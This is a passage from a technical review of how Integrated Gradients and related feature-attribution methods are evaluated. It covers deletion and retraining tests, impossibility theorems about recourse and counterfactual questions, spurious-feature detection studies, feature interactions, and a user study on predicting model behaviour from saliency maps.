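$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of spatial frequencies into an image. The search fixes the frequencies' strengths $r$ at their averages over the dataset, which keeps the image statistically similar to a photograph, and adjusts only their phases $\varphi$. The function $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last hidden layer. If the search succeeds, that layer outputs zeros, and the class scores come only from the final layer's constant terms. The test then replaces pixels in every photograph with pixels from this image.

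The computed image removed information more efficiently than the existing replacements while staying closer to the training data. This doesn't show whether the rankings it produces are better, because nobody knows the correct ranking for ResNet50. The search for the image may also stop at a poor solution. An image that produces zeros as a whole may not do so when the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph. Each network also needs its own image, which makes deletion scores harder to compare between networks.

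### When a method and its test share a baseline

A deletion test gives better scores to baselines that resemble its own replacement value. In a linear model, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly IG's score for feature $i$ when the baseline is $r$, so $r$ is always the baseline that scores best.

For example, let $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with input (0.6, 0.9), where 0 is black and 0.5 is grey.

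| Method | Scores | Removed first | Deletion with black | Deletion with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | (1.2, 0.9) | $x_1$ | **0.9** | 3.4 |
| IG, grey baseline | (0.2, 0.4) | $x_2$ | 1.2 | **3.2** |

Lower is better, so each version wins on its own test. Both sets of scores are correct descriptions of the same model.

The match isn't exact for deep networks, but the same tendency may explain the earlier results for blurred and mask baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that a uniform-noise baseline might do better still if the test also replaced pixels with uniform noise. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing methods under identical perturbations. That is sensible but doesn't remove the bias, since both methods in the example faced identical tests. A result is stronger if it holds for several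 replacement values, including some that no competing method uses as a baseline.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and co-workers (2019) designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to test whether accuracy falls because removing pixels destroys information or because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. They compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scored pixels in both, and train a new network on the altered training images. The new network has trained on such images, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain a fall in test accuracy.

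IG did badly. On large photograph datasets, removing the pixels that IG ranked highest did no more damage than removing random ones.

This result is weaker evidence against IG than it appears, because ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one IG explained. In the hospital example, IG correctly gives all the credit to the Celsius column. If we delete that column and retrain, the new network learns to use Fahrenheit and does just as well. We could then conclude that the attribution was wrong, even though it was right about the original network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes this objection with two correlated features. The problem also affects photographs, which contain many correlated pixels. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the attribution map traces the outline of a teapot, deleting the top pixels leaves a teapot-shaped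 gap that the new network can learn to recognize.

A good ROAR result shows that the highlighted pixels held information about the class that the remaining pixels couldn't easily replace. This is a claim about the data, so we need other evidence to infer that the original network used those pixels.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and co-workers (2018) proposed a check that takes less computation. They computed attribution maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. If the maps hardly change, the method may depend mostly on the input image rather than on what the network learned. An edge detector fails this check completely because it doesn't use the network.

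With a black baseline, IG always gives black pixels a score of 0, so its maps look partly alike whatever the network's weights are. For a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, and even an untrained network produces a map with the digit's outline. A reader could take that outline as evidence that the network recognises the digit.

Similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights can also be correct. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example in which noise is scattered through every image of a handwritten digit, and the noise's brightness depends on the digit. Expected gradients, the version of IG that averages over baselines from the training data, gave similar maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for one with random weights. The trained network relied on the scattered pixels, so its map wasn't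 wrong.

Passing this check therefore shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A method whose scores came from a random number generator seeded with the weights would also pass.

### Planted shortcuts

A more direct approach is to build a dataset in which we know what the network has to use. Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a small patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the label. For digit $y$ the brightness is $255 \times y/9$, so it runs from black for 0 to white for 9. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* trained a network on a version of this dataset to over 99% accuracy, then removed the patch from the test images to confirm that the network relied heavily on it.

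Expected gradients highlighted the patch. An edge detector with some smoothing highlighted the digits, which most people would expect a good digit classifier to use. This result is good evidence for expected gradients and shows clearly why plausibility can't replace faithfulness. It doesn't automatically extend to IG with a black baseline. The patch is black in every image of a 0, so IG would give it a score of exactly 0 there, even though the patch identifies the digit.

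In Bastings and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, IG's success in finding planted tokens varied widely with the baseline and the dataset.

These tests come closest to providing a known correct answer, but they cover only the kind of cue that the researchers planted. A corner patch is compact, sufficient by itself and always in the same place. Finding it is good evidence that the method can find such a shortcut in a similar model. It is much weaker evidence that the method can find a cue spread over a whole sentence, or one that matters only in combination with others.

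### Finding the example that matters in a prompt

In-context learning is when a language model learns a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Attribution can score how much each example influenced the answer. The two main studies of IG on this problem reached opposite conclusions.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, presented at a 2025 workshop) found that IG reliably captured the influence of individual examples on a model's predictions. Later examples generally scored higher, which matched earlier results from gradient-free methods. This agreement is some evidence that IG is faithful, because those methods don't share its path or its numerical errors. But the agreement is about an average pattern across positions, and a method could reproduce that pattern and still score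 the wrong example highest in a given prompt.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods on individual prompts that each contain one decisive example. In one task, the model sees that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A third example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution method succeeds if it gives that example the highest score. The second-highest score also counts, because the model has to compare the example with at least one other.

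Ye and colleagues ran six such tasks, each with 360 questions. One task was to look up a value listed in the prompt. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and discarded wrong answers, so that a failure to find the decisive example wouldn't simply reflect a failure to solve the problem.

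IG had the lowest accuracy of the three gradient methods on all six tasks. The simplest of the three, the size of the gradient at the finished prompt, usually did best, but erasing each example in turn did best overall. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Ye and colleagues suggest that IG did poorly because of its path. Scaling a whole prompt up from zero may pass through inputs that no longer pose the same task, whereas scaling up the embedding of a single word like "excellent" may pass through something like "decent".

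That explanation is plausible, but the comparison also put IG at a disadvantage. For the other methods, Ye and colleagues explained the difference between the probabilities of the right answer and the answer the rival rule would give. This cancels whatever makes both answers likely, such as the format of the prompt. For IG, they explained only the probability of the right answer. They also used the default settings of the software library Captum, which use 50 steps, far fewer than Wang and Atanasova needed for models of similar size. They did vary the baseline for the smallest Gemma model, and zero embeddings beat padding tokens on every task. The study is therefore good evidence that IG with common settings can miss the decisive example, but weaker evidence that a carefully computed, contrastive IG would miss it.

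The results for erasure also show a problem with the answer key. Erasing the decisive example makes the task ambiguous, so erasure should find that example nearly every time, but with the smallest Gemma model it often didn't. The table shows how often this model still answered correctly without the decisive example in the prompt, and how often erasure ranked that example first.

| Task | Right without it, if rule A is correct | Right without it, if rule B is correct | Erasure ranks it first |
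|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position (A) or the odd one out (B) | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters (A) or multiply them (B) | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb ends in "-ing" (A) or sentence starts with "The" (B) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective (A) or is in title case (B) | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the first task, the model almost always defaults to rule A. When rule A is also correct, the decisive example doesn't change the answer, so erasure gives it a low score. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure of erasure. But if the model would have given the same answer anyway, the low score may describe the model accurately even though it disagrees with the answer key, which describes only the task. Default rules can't fully explain the low scores, though. The second and fourth tasks have defaults of similar strength, but erasure found the decisive example in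 92.2% of cases in one and 51.1% in the other.

The two studies may also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the lookup task, Ye and colleagues found that IG did better with the smallest Gemma model when the relevant example came last, which fits the higher scores that Datta and colleagues found for later examples. If the model relies more on recent examples, IG's scores reflect a real bias. If the preference comes from IG, then IG will find the right example mainly when it is near the end. Measuring the effect of erasing the same example at different positions in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

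## What a score implies about changing the input

The one-feature model $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ outputs 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so IG gives $x$ a score of +1. But the slope is $3 - 4x$, which is −1 at the input. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, and lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises the output to 1.08.

Both the score and the slope are correct. If $x$ is the dose of a drug and $f$ the predicted benefit, the score means this dose is better than none, and the slope means a slightly smaller dose would be better still. The benefit peaks at a dose of 0.75, and IG averages the slopes on both sides of the peak. A doctor who took the positive score as a reason to raise the dose would be wrong, and checking completeness wouldn't reveal the mistake.

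Whether to raise the dose is a counterfactual question, one about what the model would output if a given feature changed. People often look to attributions to answer such questions. For example, a rejected borrower wants to know what to change, and a developer wants to know whether changing an irrelevant feature would change the output.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many kinds of model, attributions can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. Suppose we want to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Let $U$ be the set of models for which it raises the output and $D$ the set for which it lowers it. A test $h$ takes the attributions $\phi(F)$ of a model $F$ and returns the probability of answering "raises". Its sensitivity and specificity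 are its worst rates of correct answers on the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{F \in U} h(\phi(F)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{F \in D} \big(1 - h(\phi(F))\big).$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. For all of them,

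$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1.$$

The test can use any rule and the scores of all the features, and it still can't beat the guesser.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different slopes further away. ReLU networks qualify because they can represent piecewise linear functions. The second is that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, or that at least some baselines do if there are many. Otherwise, the scores would depend only on the model's behaviour within that neighbourhood.

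Two small models show how the proof works. Each has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and the input can change by up to 0.2.

| Model | Slope below 0.8 | Slope above 0.8 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Near the input, A falls as $x$ grows and B rises, but both have a score of 1, so a test can't distinguish them. If it outputs "raises" with probability $p$, it is correct for B with probability $p$ and for A with probability $1 - p$. Its worst-case rates can't be higher than these, so they sum to at most 1.

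The general proof leaves the model unchanged near the input, adds a linear piece outside that region, and adjusts its slope until the score reaches any chosen value. Linearity and completeness determine how much the added piece changes the score. Any behaviour near the input is therefore compatible with any score, including zero or a large score of the wrong sign.

The plain gradient does tell A and B apart, since it is −1 for one and 1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, on tasks where IG and SHAP can fail, the gradient succeeds if the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger changes it can fail too, because a model's output may be rising at the input but start to fall just beyond it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a similar trade-off for explanations that approximate a complex model with a simple one. An explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood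 always fails in some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

### From the worst case to typical models

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often IG misleads people about the models they use. A rule that was right for 99% of models could still have a sensitivity of zero, because sensitivity is measured on the least favourable model. Model A was deliberately built to have a misleading score, and networks aren't normally trained to do that.

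The theorem also doesn't show that IG's scores are wrong about the change from the baseline to the input. In both A and B, that change raises the output by 1, as the scores indicate. The mistake is to use the scores to predict the effect of other changes to the input. With several features, a score can even fail to predict what happens when only its own feature returns to the baseline, as the product $x_1x_2$ showed.

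Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for simple polynomials drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign for the local effect between 25% and 50% of the time. But the proof relies on baselines spread around a mean of zero, whereas standard IG uses a single baseline, and this makes a large difference.

For the function $ax + bx^2$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope is $a + 2b$. With a single baseline of 0, the score is $a + b$, and its sign differs from the slope's in about 10% of draws. If we average over baselines with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the score is $a$, and the signs differ in about 35% of draws. The figure of at least a quarter therefore applies better to methods that average over baselines, such as expected gradients, than to IG with one baseline.

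The experiments provide better evidence about practice because they use trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset and tested 20 examples for each, on two tasks. The recourse task was to infer from the attributions which way to move a feature to improve the outcome. The spurious-feature task was to infer whether changing a feature affected the model's output at all. They varied the score threshold for a "yes" and plotted the resulting trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

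IG and SHAP were close to chance on both tasks. Simpler methods that depend on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images. With about 200 examples per dataset, the experiments could have missed a small advantage over guessing, but a method that reliably answered these questions should have scored clearly above chance. The image results suggest that moving the baseline closer to the input wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, since the local methods failed there too.

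### Recourse

In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and many lenders list the features with the highest attribution scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (*Feature Responsiveness Scores*, 2024) examined whether such lists give applicants recourse, the ability to change a decision by changing their own circumstances. They trained models on three lending datasets, listed up to four features for each rejected applicant, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval.

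The table shows, for a logistic regression model, the share of rejected applicants whose list contained at least one such feature. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs near the input. Some versions of the lists leave out features that nobody can change, such as age.

| How the list was chosen | Home equity credit | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
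| SHAP | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| SHAP, changeable features only | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |
| LIME | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| LIME, changeable features only | 23.2% | 40.6% | 44.0% |

The best possible figures are well below 100% because many applicants couldn't get approval by changing one feature. In the home equity data, 36.8% had to change at least two features, and for 22.2% no possible change would have worked. SHAP therefore succeeded for a little over half of the applicants for whom any list could have succeeded. Those with no route to approval still received a list of features, which could easily have made them think that changing these would help.

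The scores fail here because they don't account for whether a person can change a feature, or whether the largest possible change is enough to cross the approval threshold. The impossibility theorem can't explain these failures, since logistic regression adds up weighted features, so each weight shows which direction is favourable. Cheon and colleagues didn't test IG, but it would have the same problem, because IG with the average applicant as the baseline gives the same attributions as the usual form of SHAP for a linear score.

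With more complex models, the direction of the needed change is uncertain too. For a model made of many decision trees, 48.1% of SHAP lists included monthly income. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could have gained approval through a change in income only by lowering it by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66% but not at 55%, so following the advice to "use less credit" could still have led to a denial.

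Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. By their definition, an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that is within the person's reach and improves the outcome enough. It is robust if it varies continuously with the input, which they require so that similar people receive similar advice.

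To raise $x^2$, for example, someone should increase a positive $x$ and decrease a negative one. If the attribution changes continuously from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although moving far enough either way would raise $x^2$.

Fokkema and colleagues' counterexample for IG is less convincing. It uses $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, and a person who wants to lower the output. The score is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. They read a negative score as advice to move left, which is wrong for large positive $x$. But dividing the score by $x$, the signed distance from the baseline, gives the average slope. For every $x$ other than 0, this has the same sign as the slope at the input, so it gives the person a correct direction. At $x = 0$, the score is zero and either direction works.

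Fokkema and colleagues also show this kind of failure with images. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, which the model measures by squaring the difference between their averages. When the averages are equal, IG gives every pixel a score of 0, even though darkening the background would make the picture acceptable. They suggest reporting a set of possible directions for changing the input instead of a single one.

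### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. For the drug model, IG can't determine whether to raise or lower the dose by 0.1, however many steps it uses, but we can find out by evaluating $f(0.9) = 1.08$ and $f(1.1) = 0.88$.

The main drawback is the number of evaluations required. The researchers put it at about 20,000 for ten features, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

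Questions about one feature at a time are cheaper. Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(F(x + a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big),$$

where $A_j(x)$ is the set of possible changes to feature $j$, including their side effects. Keeping an account open for three more years, for example, also makes its owner three years older. In one of their examples, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

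When there were too many possible changes to list, Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 per feature. If 1% of the changes led to approval, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 1%. A table with 20 columns requires 10,000 model runs per person, which is practical for a lending model. An image of 100 by 100 pixels requires five million, far more than IG needs. Grouping the pixels into regions reduces the runs to a manageable number, but the answers then apply to whole regions.

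Agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for these queries. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared IG, another gradient-based score and SHAP on internal features of one model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In one part of the experiment, the methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly matched the measured effects of intervening on the features. The experiment covered only one layer and one task.

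In the same experiment, deleting a feature seemed to spread its activity over many others, each of which changed too little to detect. A direct query that finds no effect therefore doesn't prove that the feature had no influence, because other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss.

### Replies and later results

Some researchers responded to the theorem by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear, and gives the theorem as a main reason for this design. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, which learns to rank a model's internal components by importance. Only the order matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no fixed total. They consider it more important that the user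 chooses the task and the method optimises its ranking directly for that task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. Their argument accepts the theorem and doesn't change its conclusion about IG.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that plain gradients have a similar problem, even though they aren't complete. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the slopes can't exceed a fixed size, because a function can have any allowed slope at one point and then return to its earlier course almost immediately. Collecting gradients at any finite number of points doesn't help either.

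The argument extends to IG for differentiable models with two or more features. Two models can be identical along the path, and so have the same scores, but differ on any finite sample of inputs away from it. A random sample will almost never contain a point on the path. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, proving that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated.

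Günther and colleagues still consider explanations helpful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They also prove that gradients become informative if the slopes' rate of change is limited, and that SHAP becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth. Their results cover only tabular data.

A limit on how fast slopes change would also let us draw some conclusions from IG about the slope at the input. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and the path has length $\ell$. A feature's average slope along the path can then differ from its slope at the input by at most $\beta\ell/2$. For $3x - 2x^2$, $\beta$ is 4 and $\ell$ is 1, so the largest possible difference is 2, which is exactly the gap between the average slope of 1 and the slope of −1 at the input. With the same $\beta$ and $\ell$, an average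 slope above 2 would guarantee a positive slope at the input.

ReLU networks have no such limit, because their slopes jump at every kink. But the last sample point in the usual sum for IG is the input itself, so software that computes the scores has already computed the slopes there. Showing those slopes next to the scores would reveal a conflict like the one in the drug example without any extra computation.

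## Whether a highly attributed region is a reason

Suppose a network grades a photograph of a retina as diseased, and the IG map is brightest on a lesion. Most people would conclude that the network gave this grade because it had found a lesion. The inference has four premises:

1. The lesion has a high score.
2. A high score means that the output depended on the lesion.
3. The network used those pixels for what a person sees there, a lesion.
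4. That use was the network's reason for its output.

A reason here is an explanation of what the network detected and how that led to the output. Someone who knows the reason should be able to predict how the network will respond to other photographs.

### The score of a region

IG scores pixels, so a person has to decide where a region ends and how to combine the scores inside it. In the retinal image that Sundararajan and colleagues published, the lesions had negative scores inside and positive scores at the edges. Adding the scores could give a lesion a total near zero, while adding their absolute values would give it a high total.

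A region's total attribution also depends on its size. If 5,000 background pixels have attributions of 0.0001 each and 500 bird pixels have attributions of 0.0006 each, the background has the higher total (0.5 against 0.3) but the bird has the higher average.

These choices don't make the premise false. Once a user has stated the baseline, the path and the region's borders, the signed scores in the region add up to a definite quantity, the region's share of the change in output from the baseline.

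### Whether the output depended on it

The dummy axiom is the best defence of inferring dependence from a score. Because IG satisfies it, a nonzero score proves that the output depends on the feature for some inputs. But the impossibility theorem showed that such a score doesn't prove that altering the feature in this photograph would change the output.

People usually take a bright region to mean more than that the network's output depends on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can distinguish a feature that a network has learned to use as evidence from one that is merely conspicuous. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each animal. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was evidence for "dog". In the second, half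 of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did.

The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals.

IG and four other attribution methods highlighted the watermark whichever version of the data the network had trained on. A watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area. Whether the watermark had been evidence for "dog" in training explained at most 3%.

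The scores could still be correct. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so their outputs depended on it to some extent. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog", and signed scores might have separated the networks better. But absolute values are common in saliency maps, and a reader of these maps could hardly have told which networks had learned the shortcut.

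Brightness explains part of the result. The methods gave the watermark much less importance when low numbers represented bright pixels. We would expect this from IG with a zero baseline, because it multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from zero.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found a similar problem with a small text tag. They trained some networks to rely on the tag and others not to, then compared each network's IG maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the average similarity, where 1 means identical.

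| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

For hand X-rays, the maps differ enough to be somewhat useful. For dogs, the difference of 0.02 is within the measurement error. The second group of networks may still have used the tag somewhat, since the criterion was that adding the tag rarely switched the prediction to the class it marked. Even so, a bright tag is poor evidence that a network's decisions depend on it.

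### What the network used it for

Some features help a model even though they carry no information about the answer on their own. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the readings are 3 and 2, and IG with a zero baseline gives them scores of 3 and −2.

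The second sensor's score is justified because the output depends on it. But someone who saw the sensor highlighted might conclude that the model was treating noise as signal, when it was removing the noise. Clark and colleagues call such features suppressors. A watermark over a cat's face can be a suppressor, because the network has to discount the watermark to recognise the face.

A highlighted region also has many properties, so a network that responds to a lesion may be using its colour, texture, position or sharp edge. Sundararajan and colleagues inferred from the positive scores around the lesions that their network focused on the boundary. If so, it might respond the same way to other sharp-edged marks, which would surprise a doctor who thought it had recognised a lesion.

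The best defence of this premise is that people can test their interpretation. For example, they can change the colour of the lesion, keep its shape, and run the network again. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test when they checked how their network classified containers without a packaging label. People use the map to choose what to change, and the network's response is the evidence.

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because something is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images, and so often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A saliency map of such a mistake, made with Grad-CAM in this experiment, can't highlight the missing patch. IG could highlight where the patch would have been if the baseline were the same image with the patch added, but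 only someone who already suspected the patch would choose that baseline.

### How the features combine

Even if we know what each region represents, we may not know how the network combines the regions. The table compares four functions of two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

| Function | Formula | IG scores | Output at (1, 1) | Output after removing one feature | Interaction |
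|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $x_1x_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2 |

AND, OR and the average have the same scores, but removing one feature has a different effect on each. Suppose the features are two lesions and the output is the predicted risk. With AND, the risk is high only when both lesions are present, so treating either one would remove it. With OR, either lesion is enough, so treating only one wouldn't change the risk. With the average, each lesion adds half the risk, so treating one would halve it.

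The scores match because IG averages slopes along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For AND, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 1. For OR, it is $1 - x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0. For the average, it is always 0.5, so all three slopes have a mean of 0.5 along the diagonal.

XOR is 1 when exactly one feature is present. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slope in $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The same holds for $x_2$, so both features get an attribution of 0. But the output depends on both features, and removing either raises it from 0 to 1. Using more integration steps or checking completeness wouldn't reveal the problem, since the attributions correctly sum to the change in output, which is 0.

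Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they "have not addressed the interactions between the input features or the logic" of the network.

In an additive model, such as an average, it is sound to infer that a feature the model uses is a reason for its output. Each feature has a separate effect, and its score is exactly the change that removing it would cause. The more a network's features interact, the less their attribution scores explain its output, and an attribution map doesn't show how much they interact.

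### Interaction scores

The last column of the table measures the effect of having both features together, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

This interaction score is different for all four functions. It is positive for AND because both features are required, negative for OR because either feature is enough, and zero for the average.

We can also apply IG to its own scores. For XOR with a zero baseline, the score of $x_1$ at any input is $x_1 - x_1x_2$. Applying IG to this function at (1, 1) gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The score of zero is therefore the sum of a positive effect of $x_1$ alone and an equal negative effect of its interaction with $x_2$. For AND, OR and the average, $x_1$ scores 0.5 at (1, 1). The same calculation splits this score into 0.25 and 0.25 for AND, 0.75 and −0.25 for OR, and 0.5 and 0 for the average.

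Interaction scores therefore solve the two-feature example, but they don't scale well. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has almost 50 million pairs. Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among three or more features. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zeros, adding any two features without the third leaves the output at 0, so every pair has an interaction of 0 when measured from the baseline.

ReLU networks create another difficulty for the version that applies IG twice, because it uses second derivatives. These are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ matches AND when the features are 0 or 1. The formula for $I$ correctly gives an interaction of 1, but second derivatives give 0 unless we smooth the kink first.

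Grouping pixels into regions makes the number of pairs manageable. The user then has to choose the regions, and the scores still don't show what the network detected in each one.

### Looking inside the network

Attributions to a network's internal parts could help with both questions, what it detects and how it combines the results. Lundstrom and colleagues extend IG to find which neurons account for a highlighted region. The idea follows from the chain rule. If $z_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ in one layer, and the whole signal passes through that layer, then

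$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_j (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Each term is the part of pixel $i$'s score that passes through neuron $j$. Adding a neuron's terms over the pixels of a lesion gives that neuron's contribution to the lesion's score. If the neuron also contributes when the image contains similar marks that aren't lesions, it probably responds to something more general than lesions.

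This narrows the search but does not finish it. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ behaves like AND, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ behaves like the average. Each has one neuron, which accounts for the whole output and receives an attribution of 0.5 through each feature. To tell the networks apart, we have to look at the neuron's threshold or test it with one feature at a time.

Neurons also need labels before they can be part of a reason people understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a human-readable description. Changing the variable must be able to change the model's behaviour.

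Common methods can fail to meet this definition. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activity, and it can succeed even if the model never uses that information. Sparse autoencoders can find striking features, but the paper cites evidence that different random seeds produce different sets.

The paper's own language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts built in before its output. The score for each possible next token is then an exact sum,

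$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. This comes much closer to a reason than a map does, because the contributions have names and people can test them by turning a concept up or down. But the sum covers only the last step. If the model detects sarcasm only when two phrases occur together, that AND happens earlier, and the contribution of "sarcasm" doesn't show it. The label may also be wrong or too broad. And the method requires training a model this way from the start, so it can't explain the networks that people already use.

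### What people can predict from a map

If attribution maps conveyed reasons, people who studied them should be able to predict a model's behaviour. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI, so that the correct explanation was known. Each person saw curves with a highlighted stretch and guessed whether the AI would label them A or B. The AI labelled a curve A if a certain stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Random ups and downs of similar size kept people from identifying that stretch without using the highlighting.

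Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it. Baer and colleagues varied how much of the highlighting overlapped with the relevant stretch.

| Overlap | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered, since people did little better than chance with the two least accurate sets of maps. But even a perfect map wasn't enough for most people. It showed where to look but not that peaks and valleys mattered. In the group with perfect maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, but only 12 of them could describe the rule. Some of the others may have learned it without being able to describe it.

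The study used one artificial rule and a short practice session, so experts who work with a model for months might do better. But the rule was also much simpler than what a large network computes.

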